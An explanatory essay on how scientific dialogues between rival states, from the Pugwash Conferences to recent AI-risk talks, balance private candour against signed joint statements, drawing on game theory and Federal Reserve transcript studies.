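# Confidentiality and public joint statements in scientific dialogues between rival states

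## What are scientific dialogues between rival states, and what can they keep private?

Scientific dialogues between rival states are meetings, usually in a series, at which researchers from countries that treat each other as adversaries discuss a danger that both countries face. The best-known series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, began in 1957 with discussions of nuclear weapons. Other meetings have covered biological weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants explain how things look from their side, try out ideas and sometimes publish something together, but they do not negotiate treaties. Since they speak only for themselves, a government can adopt what they come up with or disown it, which diplomats call deniability.

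Every such meeting has to settle what stays confidential and what is published under the participants' names, and people will often say in private what they could not put in print. One example comes from two Pugwash meetings in England in 1962. The American arms control analyst D. G. Brennan (1963), in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs*, described a lunch with General Talensky, a Soviet military writer who regularly attended the conferences. Talensky in effect admitted that Soviet control over its nuclear weapons was incomplete. He mentioned a friend who commanded a division and had orders not to use his nuclear weapons without authorisation, but said the friend might fire them anyway if the division faced destruction, "instructions or no instructions" in Brennan's paraphrase.

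Talensky could discuss a failure of nuclear command over lunch, but he could not promise Soviet readers an uncensored journal on arms control. He was also one of three Soviet editors of a planned joint journal on the subject. At the London meeting, the three told their Western colleagues that no Russian edition could circulate freely in the Soviet Union, at least at first. They offered to contribute papers and arrange a controlled distribution of some copies of the English edition. Brennan guessed that they did so because the fallback plan for the journal would have required Soviet officials to print and distribute papers on their most sensitive subjects, with no veto over the Western half. The Western editors dropped the project.

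Like the soldier Talensky, the Soviet scientists had official positions that could differ from their private views. In 1960 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked the Pugwash committee to send delegates to a disarmament congress in Moscow. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (2001) recalled that he opposed the request as a propaganda exercise and won the argument, and that Topchiev then took him aside and thanked him warmly.

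Participants can sometimes say in public what they say in private. In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union could detect nuclear weapons on ships without going aboard. The Soviet physicist Roald Sagdeev privately told his American colleague Frank von Hippel that they had to clean this up, according to von Hippel in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025). Von Hippel reported in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that two months after the announcement, Soviet scientists brought a manuscript to a joint workshop in Key West that found no technical basis for the claim. By then glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of openness, had changed what a Soviet scientist could safely write. How much a participant can sign probably depends at least as much on politics at home as on what the organisers do.

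### Official and unofficial tracks

The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" in 1981, according to Fraser (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, to separate unofficial contacts between adversaries from the work of professional diplomats. There are now three labels in common use:

- **Track 1**: official talks between governments.
- **Track 1.5**: unofficial talks that include officials, who take part in a private capacity.
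- **Track 2**: unofficial talks among people who do not represent governments.

The 2024 US-China talks on AI in Geneva were Track 1. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives a US-China dialogue on nuclear weapons as an example of Track 1.5. That dialogue ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought together think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving officials and officers. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, also runs a Track 2 dialogue between American and Russian experts on cyber threats to nuclear weapons.

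The borders between tracks are blurry. Fraser also counts as Track 1.5 meetings that private citizens attend under something close to government instructions, which would cover a good many Soviet delegations. Kaye (2005), in *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy*, narrows Track 2 by requiring that participants have some access to policymakers, which excludes purely academic conferences. A track label therefore establishes whether anyone at the table speaks for a state, but it is a much weaker guide to how freely a given person can talk.

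### Why scientists

Rotblat thought the first Pugwash meeting went well largely because of who came. About 70 per cent of the participants were physicists. They knew one another personally or from each other's papers, they trusted each other's integrity, and their training had taught them to respect facts. The historians Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, describe the "common language of science" as part of how the organisation presented itself. Western critics nonetheless called the participants naive or worse, and the organisers had to watch for manipulation by Moscow.

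Von Hippel tells a story that supports Rotblat. In April 1986 he went with a group of parliamentarians to meet the Soviet foreign minister, and the two sides exchanged prepared courtesies over tea. He then took them to meet the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who began by asking whether they had any good ideas. The two physicists left with a plan for a workshop the following month. One of the parliamentarians said afterwards, "You scientists can talk to each other!" Von Hippel compares independent scientists to scouts because they explore technical questions before government experts have permission to do so.

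Both men were insiders to these meetings and proud of them. Brennan's private notes are less flattering, and they show that shared scientific training did not guarantee a substantive discussion. At the lunch he proposed a remedy to Talensky, and later to three other Soviet participants. Each weapon would have a combination lock, and a distant headquarters would hold the combination. Igor Tamm, a Nobel laureate in physics, gave no substantive reply. Only the fusion physicist Lev Artsimovich, one of the four, engaged with the idea. After half a minute's thought, he pointed out that the headquarters would become a very attractive target.

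A deeper objection is that the technical part of a security problem cannot be cleanly separated from the political part. In the summer of 1958, British, American and Soviet scientists met officially in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations to monitor a nuclear test ban. When diplomats took over that autumn, the American side presented new evidence that the network might have to be larger. According to William Sweet's account, printed alongside von Hippel's article, the Soviet side could not believe that Washington would change its position on something so important for purely scientific reasons. The 2024 AI talks had a cruder version of the problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted.

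### Five things to keep private, or not

"Confidential" can mean several things, and a meeting can be strict about one and relaxed about the others.

Participants can keep the existence of a meeting private. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, describes some of its dialogues in *Diplomatic Dialogue* but says it leaves out other, more discreet ones. In July and October 2023, staff from the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva. The public learned of the meetings in January 2024, when the Financial Times reported them (Firstpost, 2024).

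Some dialogues announce their meetings publicly but keep the participants' names private. Pugwash chose its participants by invitation, and often by word of mouth, but printed their names on its first statement.

Pugwash kept journalists out of its sessions but told them at the end which issues participants had discussed, according to Scientific Russia.

Dialogues usually keep **who said what** private through the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute that devised it. The rule can apply to all or part of a meeting, and Chatham House publishes a single definitive wording. Participants "are free to use the information received", but they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of the speaker(s)", nor those of any other participant.

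Under the Rule, a participant may repeat an argument, publish it, or build a policy paper on it, so long as nobody can tell where it came from. The wording also allows a participant to say that the meeting took place and what it was about. But it has no exception for one's own ministry, so on a literal reading, a delegate who goes home and reports what a particular general said has broken the Rule. The Rule also protects people poorly in a small group. If only one Soviet general is at the table, people will soon work out who made a remark about a friend who commands a division. When the Rule is not strict enough, Chatham House may hold an event "off the record" instead. That phrase has no standard definition, so the participants have to agree on what it covers.

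**What governments learn.** The 2023 AI talks were secret from the public, but the governments knew about them, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tech and geopolitics*. Pugwash was partly meant to pass ideas quietly to governments. The American physicist Richard Garwin told Peace Magazine that at meetings in Moscow the Russians would occasionally all leave the room. Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, and they understood that someone was recording them.

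Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a guide for donors, advises organisers to warn participants that their counterparts may report everything home. It also warns that either side may use the meeting to collect intelligence or plant false claims. Brennan considered this last possibility in 1962, after General Talensky told a working group that the Soviet Union now had plenty of mobile missiles, which are hard to destroy in a first strike. Brennan noted that Talensky might have made the remark precisely so that it would appear in memoranda like Brennan's own.

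Private records of these dialogues can also become public later. Brennan marked his notes private and asked readers not to quote them, but the notes, which name most of the Soviet speakers, are now on a Harvard website.

### What can come out

The possible products run from nothing at all to work that strangers can check.

| Output | Who stands behind it | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | The participants go home |
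| Private briefing | The person who gives it | A conversation or memo for officials |
| Readout | The organiser | A published summary that binds no participant |
| Committee statement | The organising committee | A text that the other participants need not endorse |
| Joint statement | Everyone who signs or adopts it | Agreed wording with names from both sides |
| Joint paper or experiment | The authors or experimenters | Data and methods open to outside checking |

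Most dialogues sit near the top of the table. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) calls the step from an unofficial meeting to an official process "transfer". The methods it lists include confidential briefings and memos, speeches, and opinion pieces. In The Washington Diplomat's *Track II Diplomacy Practitioner Creates Space to Open Up Dialogue*, Randa Slim, who runs Track 2 talks on the Middle East, says her group usually posts public memos on its website because she wants the ideas to spread as widely as possible.

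Some products of these dialogues are hard to classify. A GCSP dialogue with American, European, Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese experts led in 2025 to a "Peace Matrix", a set of possible steps towards security in Europe. GCSP presents it as a recommendation to policymakers, and its brochure names no signatories, so an outsider cannot tell whether the Russian and Ukrainian experts each accept all of it. A reader would need to check this before citing such a text as common ground between the two sides.

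A joint statement removes that doubt, but it can limit what participants say. The Pugwash Conference's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada* (1957) carries twenty names, three of them Soviet and one Chinese. The signatories acknowledged that people with such different politics find it hard to agree on controversial matters. They also wrote that they had tried not to sharpen differences between nations by, for instance, stressing technical points that one bloc would dislike. Not everyone who attends a meeting signs its statement. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, was at Pugwash, but his name is not on the list.

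Scientists who sign a joint statement commit themselves, not their state. In May 1988, for example, Sagdeev signed a joint proposal with American scientists to ban nuclear reactors in Earth orbit. Von Hippel writes that the Soviet specialists who built such reactors responded with an article through the state news agency, then sent a delegation to the United States to offer some of the reactors for sale.

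Joint technical work requires less political agreement but reveals more. In July 1989, American physicists placed a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard a Soviet cruiser, directly above a live warhead, and Soviet teams took their own measurements. Everyone could look at the spectrum without having to agree on who was to blame for the arms race.

### Signs of trust, and of use

Organisers nearly always say that their meetings build trust. Founders Pledge complains that people use the phrase without explaining what it means or how it leads to any change in policy. A workable definition of trust is a willingness to take some risk by disclosing something to the other side or relying on it. This defines trust by what participants do, so there can be evidence of it.

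Disclosure is the most direct evidence, provided that the speaker risks something by it. Talensky's boast about mobile missiles carried no risk for him and made his country look strong. His story about the division commander is better evidence, though it could also serve as a warning that any conventional war in Europe would turn nuclear. Coming back after a crisis between their governments is also considerable evidence, since it would be easier and safer for participants to stay away.

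Changed minds also count, but they need to be interpreted carefully. Kaye points out that people can still dislike an adversary yet change their view of whether cooperation is in their interest. She argues that France came to see cooperation with Germany this way well before any warmth developed. Contact can also make people more pessimistic. One Israeli participant she interviewed met a Syrian at an unofficial dialogue and came away convinced, perhaps rightly, that the gap between them was unbridgeable, which he had not believed before.

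Public commitments need a different test. A commitment is useful if it is specific, if outsiders can check whether anyone keeps it, and if it has uptake, meaning that its idea or wording can be traced in an official position, rule, agreement or institution. The 1957 statement declared that "war must be finally eliminated", which is not specific. Sagdeev's proposal on orbiting reactors was specific, and other countries could have checked compliance, but it contradicted Soviet policy at the time.

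Dialogues rarely influence official policy, and it is hard to prove when they do. Kaye describes three stages: a dialogue influences the people who attend, they adapt the ideas to conditions at home, and the ideas then reach official policy. She finds that few dialogues reach the last stage and that much of the writing on the subject overstates their impact. Private briefings leave few written records, so some real influence must go unrecorded. But the people who claim such influence often ran the meeting, so their claims need support from documents or from officials who had no stake in it.

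Attendance is a poor measure of a dialogue's influence on policy. Kaye counted hundreds of unofficial dialogues across the Middle East and South Asia, but they had led to little policy change, and a government may send people mainly to listen. Press coverage is not much better as a measure, although it can be a useful tool. Thomas Cochran, who organised the American side of the 1989 warhead measurements, argued that politicians ignore technical papers but notice a demonstration that reaches the front page of The New York Times. Such coverage shows that people heard about an event, not that a government acted on it. A confidential meeting that goes to plan gets no coverage, and the 2023 AI talks made the news only because people who knew about them spoke to a reporter.

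## Why do confidentiality and public statements pull against each other?

When somebody tells a reporter about a private meeting, as happened with the 2023 AI talks, it probably harms the next meeting, because everyone there now thinks a leak is more likely. A planned joint statement can have a similar effect, because participants know from the start that strangers will read about the meeting and see their names, and they choose their words accordingly. But outsiders can only use what somebody publishes, and they have more reason to believe it if someone put their name to it.

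### What a leak costs

Suppose a remark is worth 2 to a participant, perhaps because it would draw a useful answer from the other side, but they lose 20 if anyone publicly attributes it to them. They break even when the risk of attribution is 10 per cent. They therefore speak if the risk is 5 per cent, which makes the expected loss 1, and keep quiet if it is 15 per cent, which makes the expected loss 3.

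The numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small change in risk can silence someone completely. The organisers may never notice, because they don't hear the remarks that people withhold. The risk also grows with the number of listeners. If each listener independently has a half per cent chance of leaking, the risk of a leak is about 5 per cent with ten listeners and about 15 per cent with thirty-three.

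The two sides may also face different penalties. Someone who would lose 60 should speak only if the risk is below 3.3 per cent, so even under the same rules, one delegation can talk freely while the other reads from notes. Speakers also count only their own gains. If the remark is worth another 10 to the other participants, the group would benefit from hearing it even at a 15 per cent risk, but the speaker has no reason to make it.

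The penalty is often an accusation of disloyalty. One Reagan administration official described the people running Pugwash as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse", according to the full version of Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*. Americans must also consider the Logan Act of 1799, which criminalises some unauthorised negotiations with foreign governments. A published text that looks like a deal is more likely to draw that charge than a conversation is.

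Publicity can hurt a proposal's chances as well as the person who made it. Kaye found that many people in the Middle East and South Asia regarded confidence-building measures, such as advance notice of military exercises, as a "foreign import" from the Cold War. A proposal looks foreign from the start if it first appears over the signatures of the adversary's experts. It is more likely to pass for a local idea if participants take it home quietly and adapt it.

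People also need to be free to voice ideas that may turn out to be wrong. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made this argument to Congress in 1993, in testimony quoted in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018). He said that members of the Fed's policy committee often tested new ideas, rejected many of them and changed their minds as they heard the evidence. He feared that if they had to worry about their half-formed thoughts being published, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Greenspan was defending his own committee's privacy, but his prediction was specific enough for economists to test later.

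### What governments get from deniable talk

Founders Pledge is unusually explicit about how an unofficial conversation could change what a state does, though it has an interest in the subject because it has made or advised on grants to several US-China dialogues. It starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms itself because it feels insecure, its rival takes this as a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. After the United States gave up biological weapons, for example, Soviet officials apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet programme, wrote that they had no doubt American offensive work continued, though they had no concrete evidence. Founders Pledge suggests that more contact between experts might have helped, but this is speculation.

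Analysts on each side can compare what they learn from a dialogue with their other information, such as satellite images. Even if nobody is honest, participants can see whom the other side sent, who defers to whom, and whether the delegation treats its own safety experts with respect. Outside experts can also work through technical problems that officials don't have time for or don't understand. Founders Pledge calls this work a "diplomatic subsidy".

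Deniability matters most for what one interviewee called trial balloons. Officials in one country ask a participant to float an idea, and the participant reports how the other side took it. Diplomats can raise the idea officially if the reaction is good, and if it is bad, nobody has to back down because no government has proposed anything. A trial balloon would not work in a published statement because the idea would become public before anyone knew whether it was acceptable.

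Privacy also makes some risks worse. In a closed meeting, only the people present can spot a false claim, and perhaps none of them knows the subject well enough. A planted boast, such as the one Brennan thought he might have heard from General Talensky, could speed up the arms race that the dialogue was supposed to slow. States have also used unofficial contacts for propaganda. The KGB and the East German Stasi funded Western peace movements and placed agents in them. An unofficial group can also interfere with official negotiations.

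### What publication adds

Suppose scientists from two rival states agree in private that a certain weapon is too dangerous to build, and each group then briefs its own government. Both governments now know that experts on both sides are worried, but neither can be sure that the other side's scientists dared to tell their own government. Each may therefore expect its rival to go ahead with the weapon and decide to build one too, so both could end up building it despite hearing the same warning.

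When scientists from both sides sign a published statement, each government can read it, knows that the other can read it, and knows that the other knows this, so the shared concern becomes common knowledge. Private briefings can approximate this if each side tells the other whom it has briefed, but then everyone has to trust those reports.

Founders Pledge suggests that joint public statements may put more pressure on governments than private advice does, and may calm fears that one's own country will fall behind or that the other side is trying to trick it into slowing down. It does not claim to have measured either effect. A lone scientist who calls for restraint is easier to dismiss as naive than one who can point to a foreign counterpart taking the same risk.

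Publication also lets outsiders judge the participants. Founders Pledge warns that a dialogue can promote one group of experts over the rest of their field. Colleagues who disagree can object to published conclusions, but they may never learn what the group recommended if it only briefs ministers. Signatories also have to explain themselves if they later argue the opposite. Officials who want to act on the advice can quote a public text in a memo or speech, which is awkward to do with a private remark from an unnamed person.

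### Aumann's game

Even if both governments want restraint, each has to decide whether to rely on the other. A game that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1990 shows how hard that decision can be. Charness (2000) describes the game and Aumann's argument about it in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the payoff to state A.

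| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both sides do best if both cooperate. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, neither gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, because cheating yields 8 and cooperating yields 9. But a side that cooperates alone gets nothing, while a defector gets at least 7 whatever the other side does.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will cooperate. If A cooperates, it gets 9 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 9*p*. If A defects, its expected payoff is 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 7 + *p*. Cooperation is better when 9*p* > 7 + *p*, or *p* > 7/8. If A is 80 per cent confident that B will cooperate, it should still defect, because it expects 7.8 from defecting and 7.2 from cooperating.

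B wants A to cooperate whatever B itself plans to do. A's cooperation raises B's payoff from 0 to 9 if B cooperates, and from 7 to 8 if B defects. B would therefore promise to cooperate whether or not it meant to, so A learns nothing from the promise. In Aumann's words, an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

Real people are more trusting than this. Charness had students in Barcelona play the game for small sums of money. In some games, one player sent the other a written message about what they intended to do. Both players cooperated in 86 per cent of the games with messages and 17 per cent of those without.

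Promises worked less well in the experiment in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), which had the same 7/8 threshold but let both players send messages. Charness reports that players promised to cooperate 81 per cent of the time and cooperated 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they could not send messages. After both players had promised, they cooperated only half the time. In a similar game where a defector had nothing to gain from the other player's cooperation, and so no reason to lie, they cooperated 96 per cent of the time after both had promised.

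A joint statement is closer to the two-way messages that Clark and colleagues tested, and their results are discouraging. Another of Charness's results may matter more for governments. When senders had to choose their move before writing their message, the results looked much more like those without messages. A state that has already funded its weapons programme is in roughly the same position as those senders. Charness also tried a prisoner's dilemma, where players gain by cheating. In that game, 79 per cent of senders promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten players cooperated. So promises can help people who already want the same outcome, but they do little to restrain someone who would rather cheat. The students in these experiments had little money at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to how ministries behave.

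Scientists who sign a statement do not control their government's move, but they can give evidence about what informed people on their side believe. The strength of that evidence depends on how risky it is to sign. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain scientist is worried about a danger. If anyone can sign without risk, worried and unworried scientists will both do so, and the official learns nothing. Now suppose that signing is risky, so that six in ten worried scientists sign but only one in ten unworried ones do. The official should then be about 86 per cent sure that a signatory is worried.

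Confidentiality and public statements conflict mainly because the risk that keeps people quiet in the meeting also makes their signatures informative. If organisers make a statement safe for everyone to sign, by clearing it with both governments or removing anything controversial, readers learn less about what the signatories think. They may still learn what each government will tolerate, which can be useful. Either way, the other government needs to be 7/8 sure of what its rival will do, and even perfect knowledge of the experts' opinions may not make it that sure.

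### What drafting does to the talks

A group that wants to publish a statement has to spend some of its time writing it. If a two-day meeting has twelve hours of sessions and drafting takes four, the group loses a third of its time for conversation. This is often the last third, when people have got to know each other and might have said something interesting.

In a discussion, participants can ask whether a claim is true, but when drafting they have to ask whether they can safely sign it. For someone who answers to a ministry, the safest sentence is one the ministry has already used. Drafting also keeps everyone in formal sessions for longer. Founders Pledge reports that Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in these sessions and are more likely to speak candidly outside them, and several of its interviewees recommended evening drinks.

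If everyone has to agree on a joint statement, the most constrained person can veto any sentence. Suppose twenty people must sign and each has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to accept a particular sentence. If their objections are independent, the sentence survives with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. This calculation exaggerates how often a sentence fails, because members of a delegation tend to have the same worries and object together. But this also means that a single instruction from one capital can remove a sentence.

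When one participant keeps objecting, organisers usually have good reason to weaken the text rather than leave that person out, because readers would often care most about the signature of someone who finds it hard to sign. Everyone will sign a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards" because each side can read its own policy into it, but this also means nobody can later show that a government has broken it.

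Drafting can also help the talks themselves. Two people can agree on "human control" in conversation and discover that they mean different things only when they try to write it down. Expecting to produce something may also make people prepare. Founders Pledge suggests that if one side keeps arriving with long research reports, the other may start doing its own research to avoid embarrassment.

It is hard to say how large these effects are, because nobody seems to have run the same dialogue with and without a joint statement and compared what people said. The best measurements of how publicity changes a closed discussion come from a central bank.

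### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its nineteen seats belong to seven governors and the presidents of twelve regional banks. All members take part in the discussion, but only twelve vote at any one meeting. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to future meetings.

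Economists can compare what committee members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication. The change in what they expected makes a good natural experiment because it came from outside the committee and surprised nearly everyone on it.

Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts of meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with Greenspan's proposal. In her corrected figures, voting members spoke against his proposed interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time, but only 7.5 per cent of the official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3 per cent of the time. The official vote is the part of these meetings that most resembles a joint statement, and some members evidently voted for policies they had just argued against.

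Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, then compared the years before and after the change. Members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan after 1993, even after Meade and Stasavage accounted for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. The pattern of votes did not change, which supports their explanation because the Fed had published the votes all along. The 2008 study uses data from the same transcripts and years as Meade's earlier article. Her correction to that article roughly halved its rates of voiced disagreement. In the correction, Meade writes that the article's conclusions still hold, but she does not mention the 2008 study.

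*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect, using 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair in about 29 per cent of their recommendations. Afterwards the rate fell by about ten percentage points for governors, and by less than half as much for the regional presidents.

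Hansen and colleagues looked at how members talked as well as whether they disagreed. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program that sorts text into topics, to compare the four years before the change with the four years after. They also separated the review of the economy, for which members prepare, from the debate on what to do about it, where members have to react to the chair and to one another.

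They expected publicity to affect newer members most, because their reputations were the least established. The right-hand column below compares a newer member's response with that of a colleague who had twenty more years at the Fed. All figures are for the policy debate and are percentages of the average before the change.

| Policy debate after 1993 | Average change | Newer members relative to veterans |
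|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +45% | +78% |

Members made longer speeches, interrupted less and asked fewer questions, much as Greenspan had predicted. Staff began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993 and may have removed short interjections, which could explain some of the average fall in interruptions and questions. But editing should affect new and old members alike, so it does not easily explain the gap between them.

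The evidence that people hid their disagreement is weaker. Hansen and colleagues found no clear change in how likely the average member was to dissent aloud. Newer members became a little more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan according to a computer-generated measure of dissent, but the difference was not statistically significant with the hand-coded measure from Meade and Stasavage.

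Hansen and colleagues also found a benefit that Greenspan had not mentioned. In the review of the economy, newer members quoted more data than before relative to veterans, and raised a wider range of topics. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, were more likely to take up those topics later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. Their measure tracks which topics others later discussed, so it cannot show that the newcomers were right.

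Iaryczower and colleagues also tried to estimate that. In their model, publicity made members more likely to recommend the correct policy overall, although results improved in recessions and worsened in booms. The main reason for the overall improvement was that members suppressed their personal biases to look competent. The finding depends on many assumptions about what members knew and wanted, but it seriously challenges the view that less disagreement means worse decisions.

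Another possibility is that members moved their disagreements into private conversations. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, argue that experts who have to debate in public will settle their differences privately beforehand. The official discussion then looks harmonious, and anyone who missed the earlier conversation has had no say. One former governor recalled that Greenspan used to visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting. The regional presidents worked in other cities and had less chance to talk privately beforehand. That would fit with the larger fall in disagreement among governors. However, Hansen and colleagues got stronger results when they left the governors out, which suggests that private meetings are not the full explanation.

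Unlike scientists in a dialogue between rival states, Fed officials serve one country, have a legal duty to set policy and can't simply stop meeting. Most of them risked nothing worse from a transcript than looking foolish five years later. A scientist from an authoritarian state may fear losing their job or their freedom, and much sooner. I expect publicity to suppress more disagreement in these dialogues, and some of the people with the most to say might not come at all.

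The Fed also published everything that members said, under their names, while a joint statement contains only what the signatories agree to reveal. The studies are therefore better evidence about leaks and open sessions than about joint statements. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 is a closer match, since the delegates debated in secret and then published a text that most of them signed. Meade and Stasavage note that James Madison believed publicity would have made the delegates more reluctant to give their true opinions, but he was a delegate himself, and there is no public convention to compare it with.

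After 1993, when outsiders could check what the Fed's regional presidents had said, the presidents' recommendations followed unemployment in their own districts, which they had not clearly done before. They seem to have spoken more for the people they represented. Delegates from rival states have much stronger reasons to do so, so this result may carry over quite well to their dialogues.

### If governments hear everything anyway

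One could object that confidentiality keeps the discussions secret only from the public, since both sides report back to their governments. Founders Pledge quotes an American participant in a US-China dialogue on AI and biology, who told the news site DefenseScoop that Chinese intelligence-gathering at the meetings was fine, because the Americans wanted to pass on information and it was "faster if they write a report".

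The objection is right about the facts, but a participant can fear different things from different audiences. Suppose the speaker's own ministry is certain to hear the remark worth 2. If the ministry's mild disapproval would do the speaker a harm of 0.5, and the risk of public attribution is still 5 per cent, the total expected harm is 1.5 and the speaker goes ahead. Confidentiality has then worked even though the government heard the remark. If the ministry's reaction would do a harm of 5, the speaker stays silent whatever the organisers promise about the press.

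A government can disown an idea that it knows all about, and may even have suggested, as long as no public record ties the idea to an official. If there were such a record, legislators, allies and newspapers would make it hard for the government to back down.

Sometimes the whole purpose of a dialogue is to reach governments. In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former American defence official told Founders Pledge that the Chinese raised this fear in unofficial dialogues, and that it reached the leaders of the Defense Department, who called their counterparts to say that no attack was coming. Only this one unnamed official describes how the message travelled. If the account is accurate, a purely public channel would have been a poor substitute, because announcing that war seemed imminent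 could have made the crisis worse.

Confidentiality rules do very little to protect someone whose own government is the main danger. According to Founders Pledge, such people still talk because officials can easily monitor the formal sessions but find it harder to follow conversations in a corridor or a bar, and because participants choose what to put in their reports. Selective reporting protects them only as long as the people they talked to are equally selective.

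## How did the Pugwash Conferences combine private talks with public statements?

The Pugwash Conferences are known for private conversation, but they began with a press conference. On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out what became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which he had signed with ten scientists, including Albert Einstein. It warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs could wipe out humanity and called on scientists to meet and work out how to avert the danger. Russell expected few reporters, so he booked a small room in Caxton Hall in London. Rotblat, who chaired the event in case anyone asked technical questions about the bomb, recalled that the press ended up packing the largest hall in the building.

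Russell wanted signatories from both the left and the right for the public appeal, but only one came from a communist country, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld. No Soviet scientist signed. Soviet scientists did attend the closed meeting two years later, and three of them signed its final statement, which was the first text to carry Soviet names.

That meeting took place in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, because the industrialist Cyrus Eaton owned a house there and offered to pay. The organisers had planned to meet in India, but the Suez crisis prevented it. They thought of the meeting as a single event, and Rotblat believed it was more likely than not to break up in disagreement.

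Kraft and Sachse count 22 scientists at the meeting, four of them from the Soviet Union. Judging by the names under Rotblat's group photograph, there were three Soviet scientists and a fourth Soviet, Vladimir Pavlichenko, whom Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, identifies as the group's KGB translator. The organisers could exclude journalists, but they could not prevent the Soviet state from having a representative at the meeting.

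### The rules and the committee

Pugwash had no written constitution and no members, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants spoke for themselves, under the Chatham House Rule and without reporters present. According to Kraft and Sachse, the organisers also set aside small rooms for impromptu talks and filled spare hours with picnics, concerts and cocktail parties.

A Continuing Committee of five ran the conferences. Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell came from Britain, Dmitri Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, from the United States. In 1958 the committee grew to nine, with three from each country. It chose the participants and topics, drew up public declarations and later decided who could talk to the press. Pugwash had no formal membership, so the committee could discipline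 people by not inviting them again.

At its first meeting, in December 1957, the committee agreed on three goals: to influence governments, to let scientists from the two blocs talk to each other, and to educate the public. It could not do all of this at once, so it planned two kinds of conference. At small private conferences, participants would discuss whatever was blocking the disarmament talks and would not have to say anything in public afterwards. Large public conferences would end with a statement and a press conference.

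Scientists in East and West wanted different things from Pugwash. When Rotblat and Rabinowitch polled American and British colleagues, only a few asked for large public meetings. In a later and much larger survey, the overwhelming majority of Soviet scientists wanted large open meetings that would influence public opinion. About 83 per cent of the Soviet scientists who received that questionnaire returned it, compared with 20 per cent in the West, and Sachse thinks the Soviet Academy of Sciences probably evaluated the replies itself. The result may therefore reflect the wishes of the Soviet leadership more than those of the scientists. The leadership treated Pugwash mainly as one more movement against nuclear arms, and Soviet scientists did not have to worry about a troublesome press at home.

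### The Vienna Declaration

The committee's most ambitious public text came out of the third conference, held in Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958. Rabinowitch and Rotblat took the six-page Vienna Declaration through several drafts. Its first four sections covered the need to end war, the requirements for ending the arms race, the likely effects of a world war and the hazards of bomb tests. The rest covered international cooperation in science, peaceful technology and the responsibilities of scientists.

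The declaration held that countries could reduce their arms only once they trusted each other more. It presented scientists as able to help build that trust, because the understanding between them was "an excellent instrument for bridging the gap between nations". This wording let the Western signatories support disarmament without endorsing Soviet calls for immediate disarmament. But the declaration mostly set out an agenda for scientists, and nobody could have used it to show that a government had broken a promise.

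Nearly 10,000 people came to hear Russell and nine other scientists speak in Vienna, and according to Rotblat, thousands of scientists in many countries later endorsed the declaration. The Soviet and Chinese press, which their governments controlled, reported on it in great detail. It made little impression further west and hardly reached the United States, whose officials the committee most wanted to influence. Americans paid more attention to Eaton, who had visited the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Moscow on his way to the conference.

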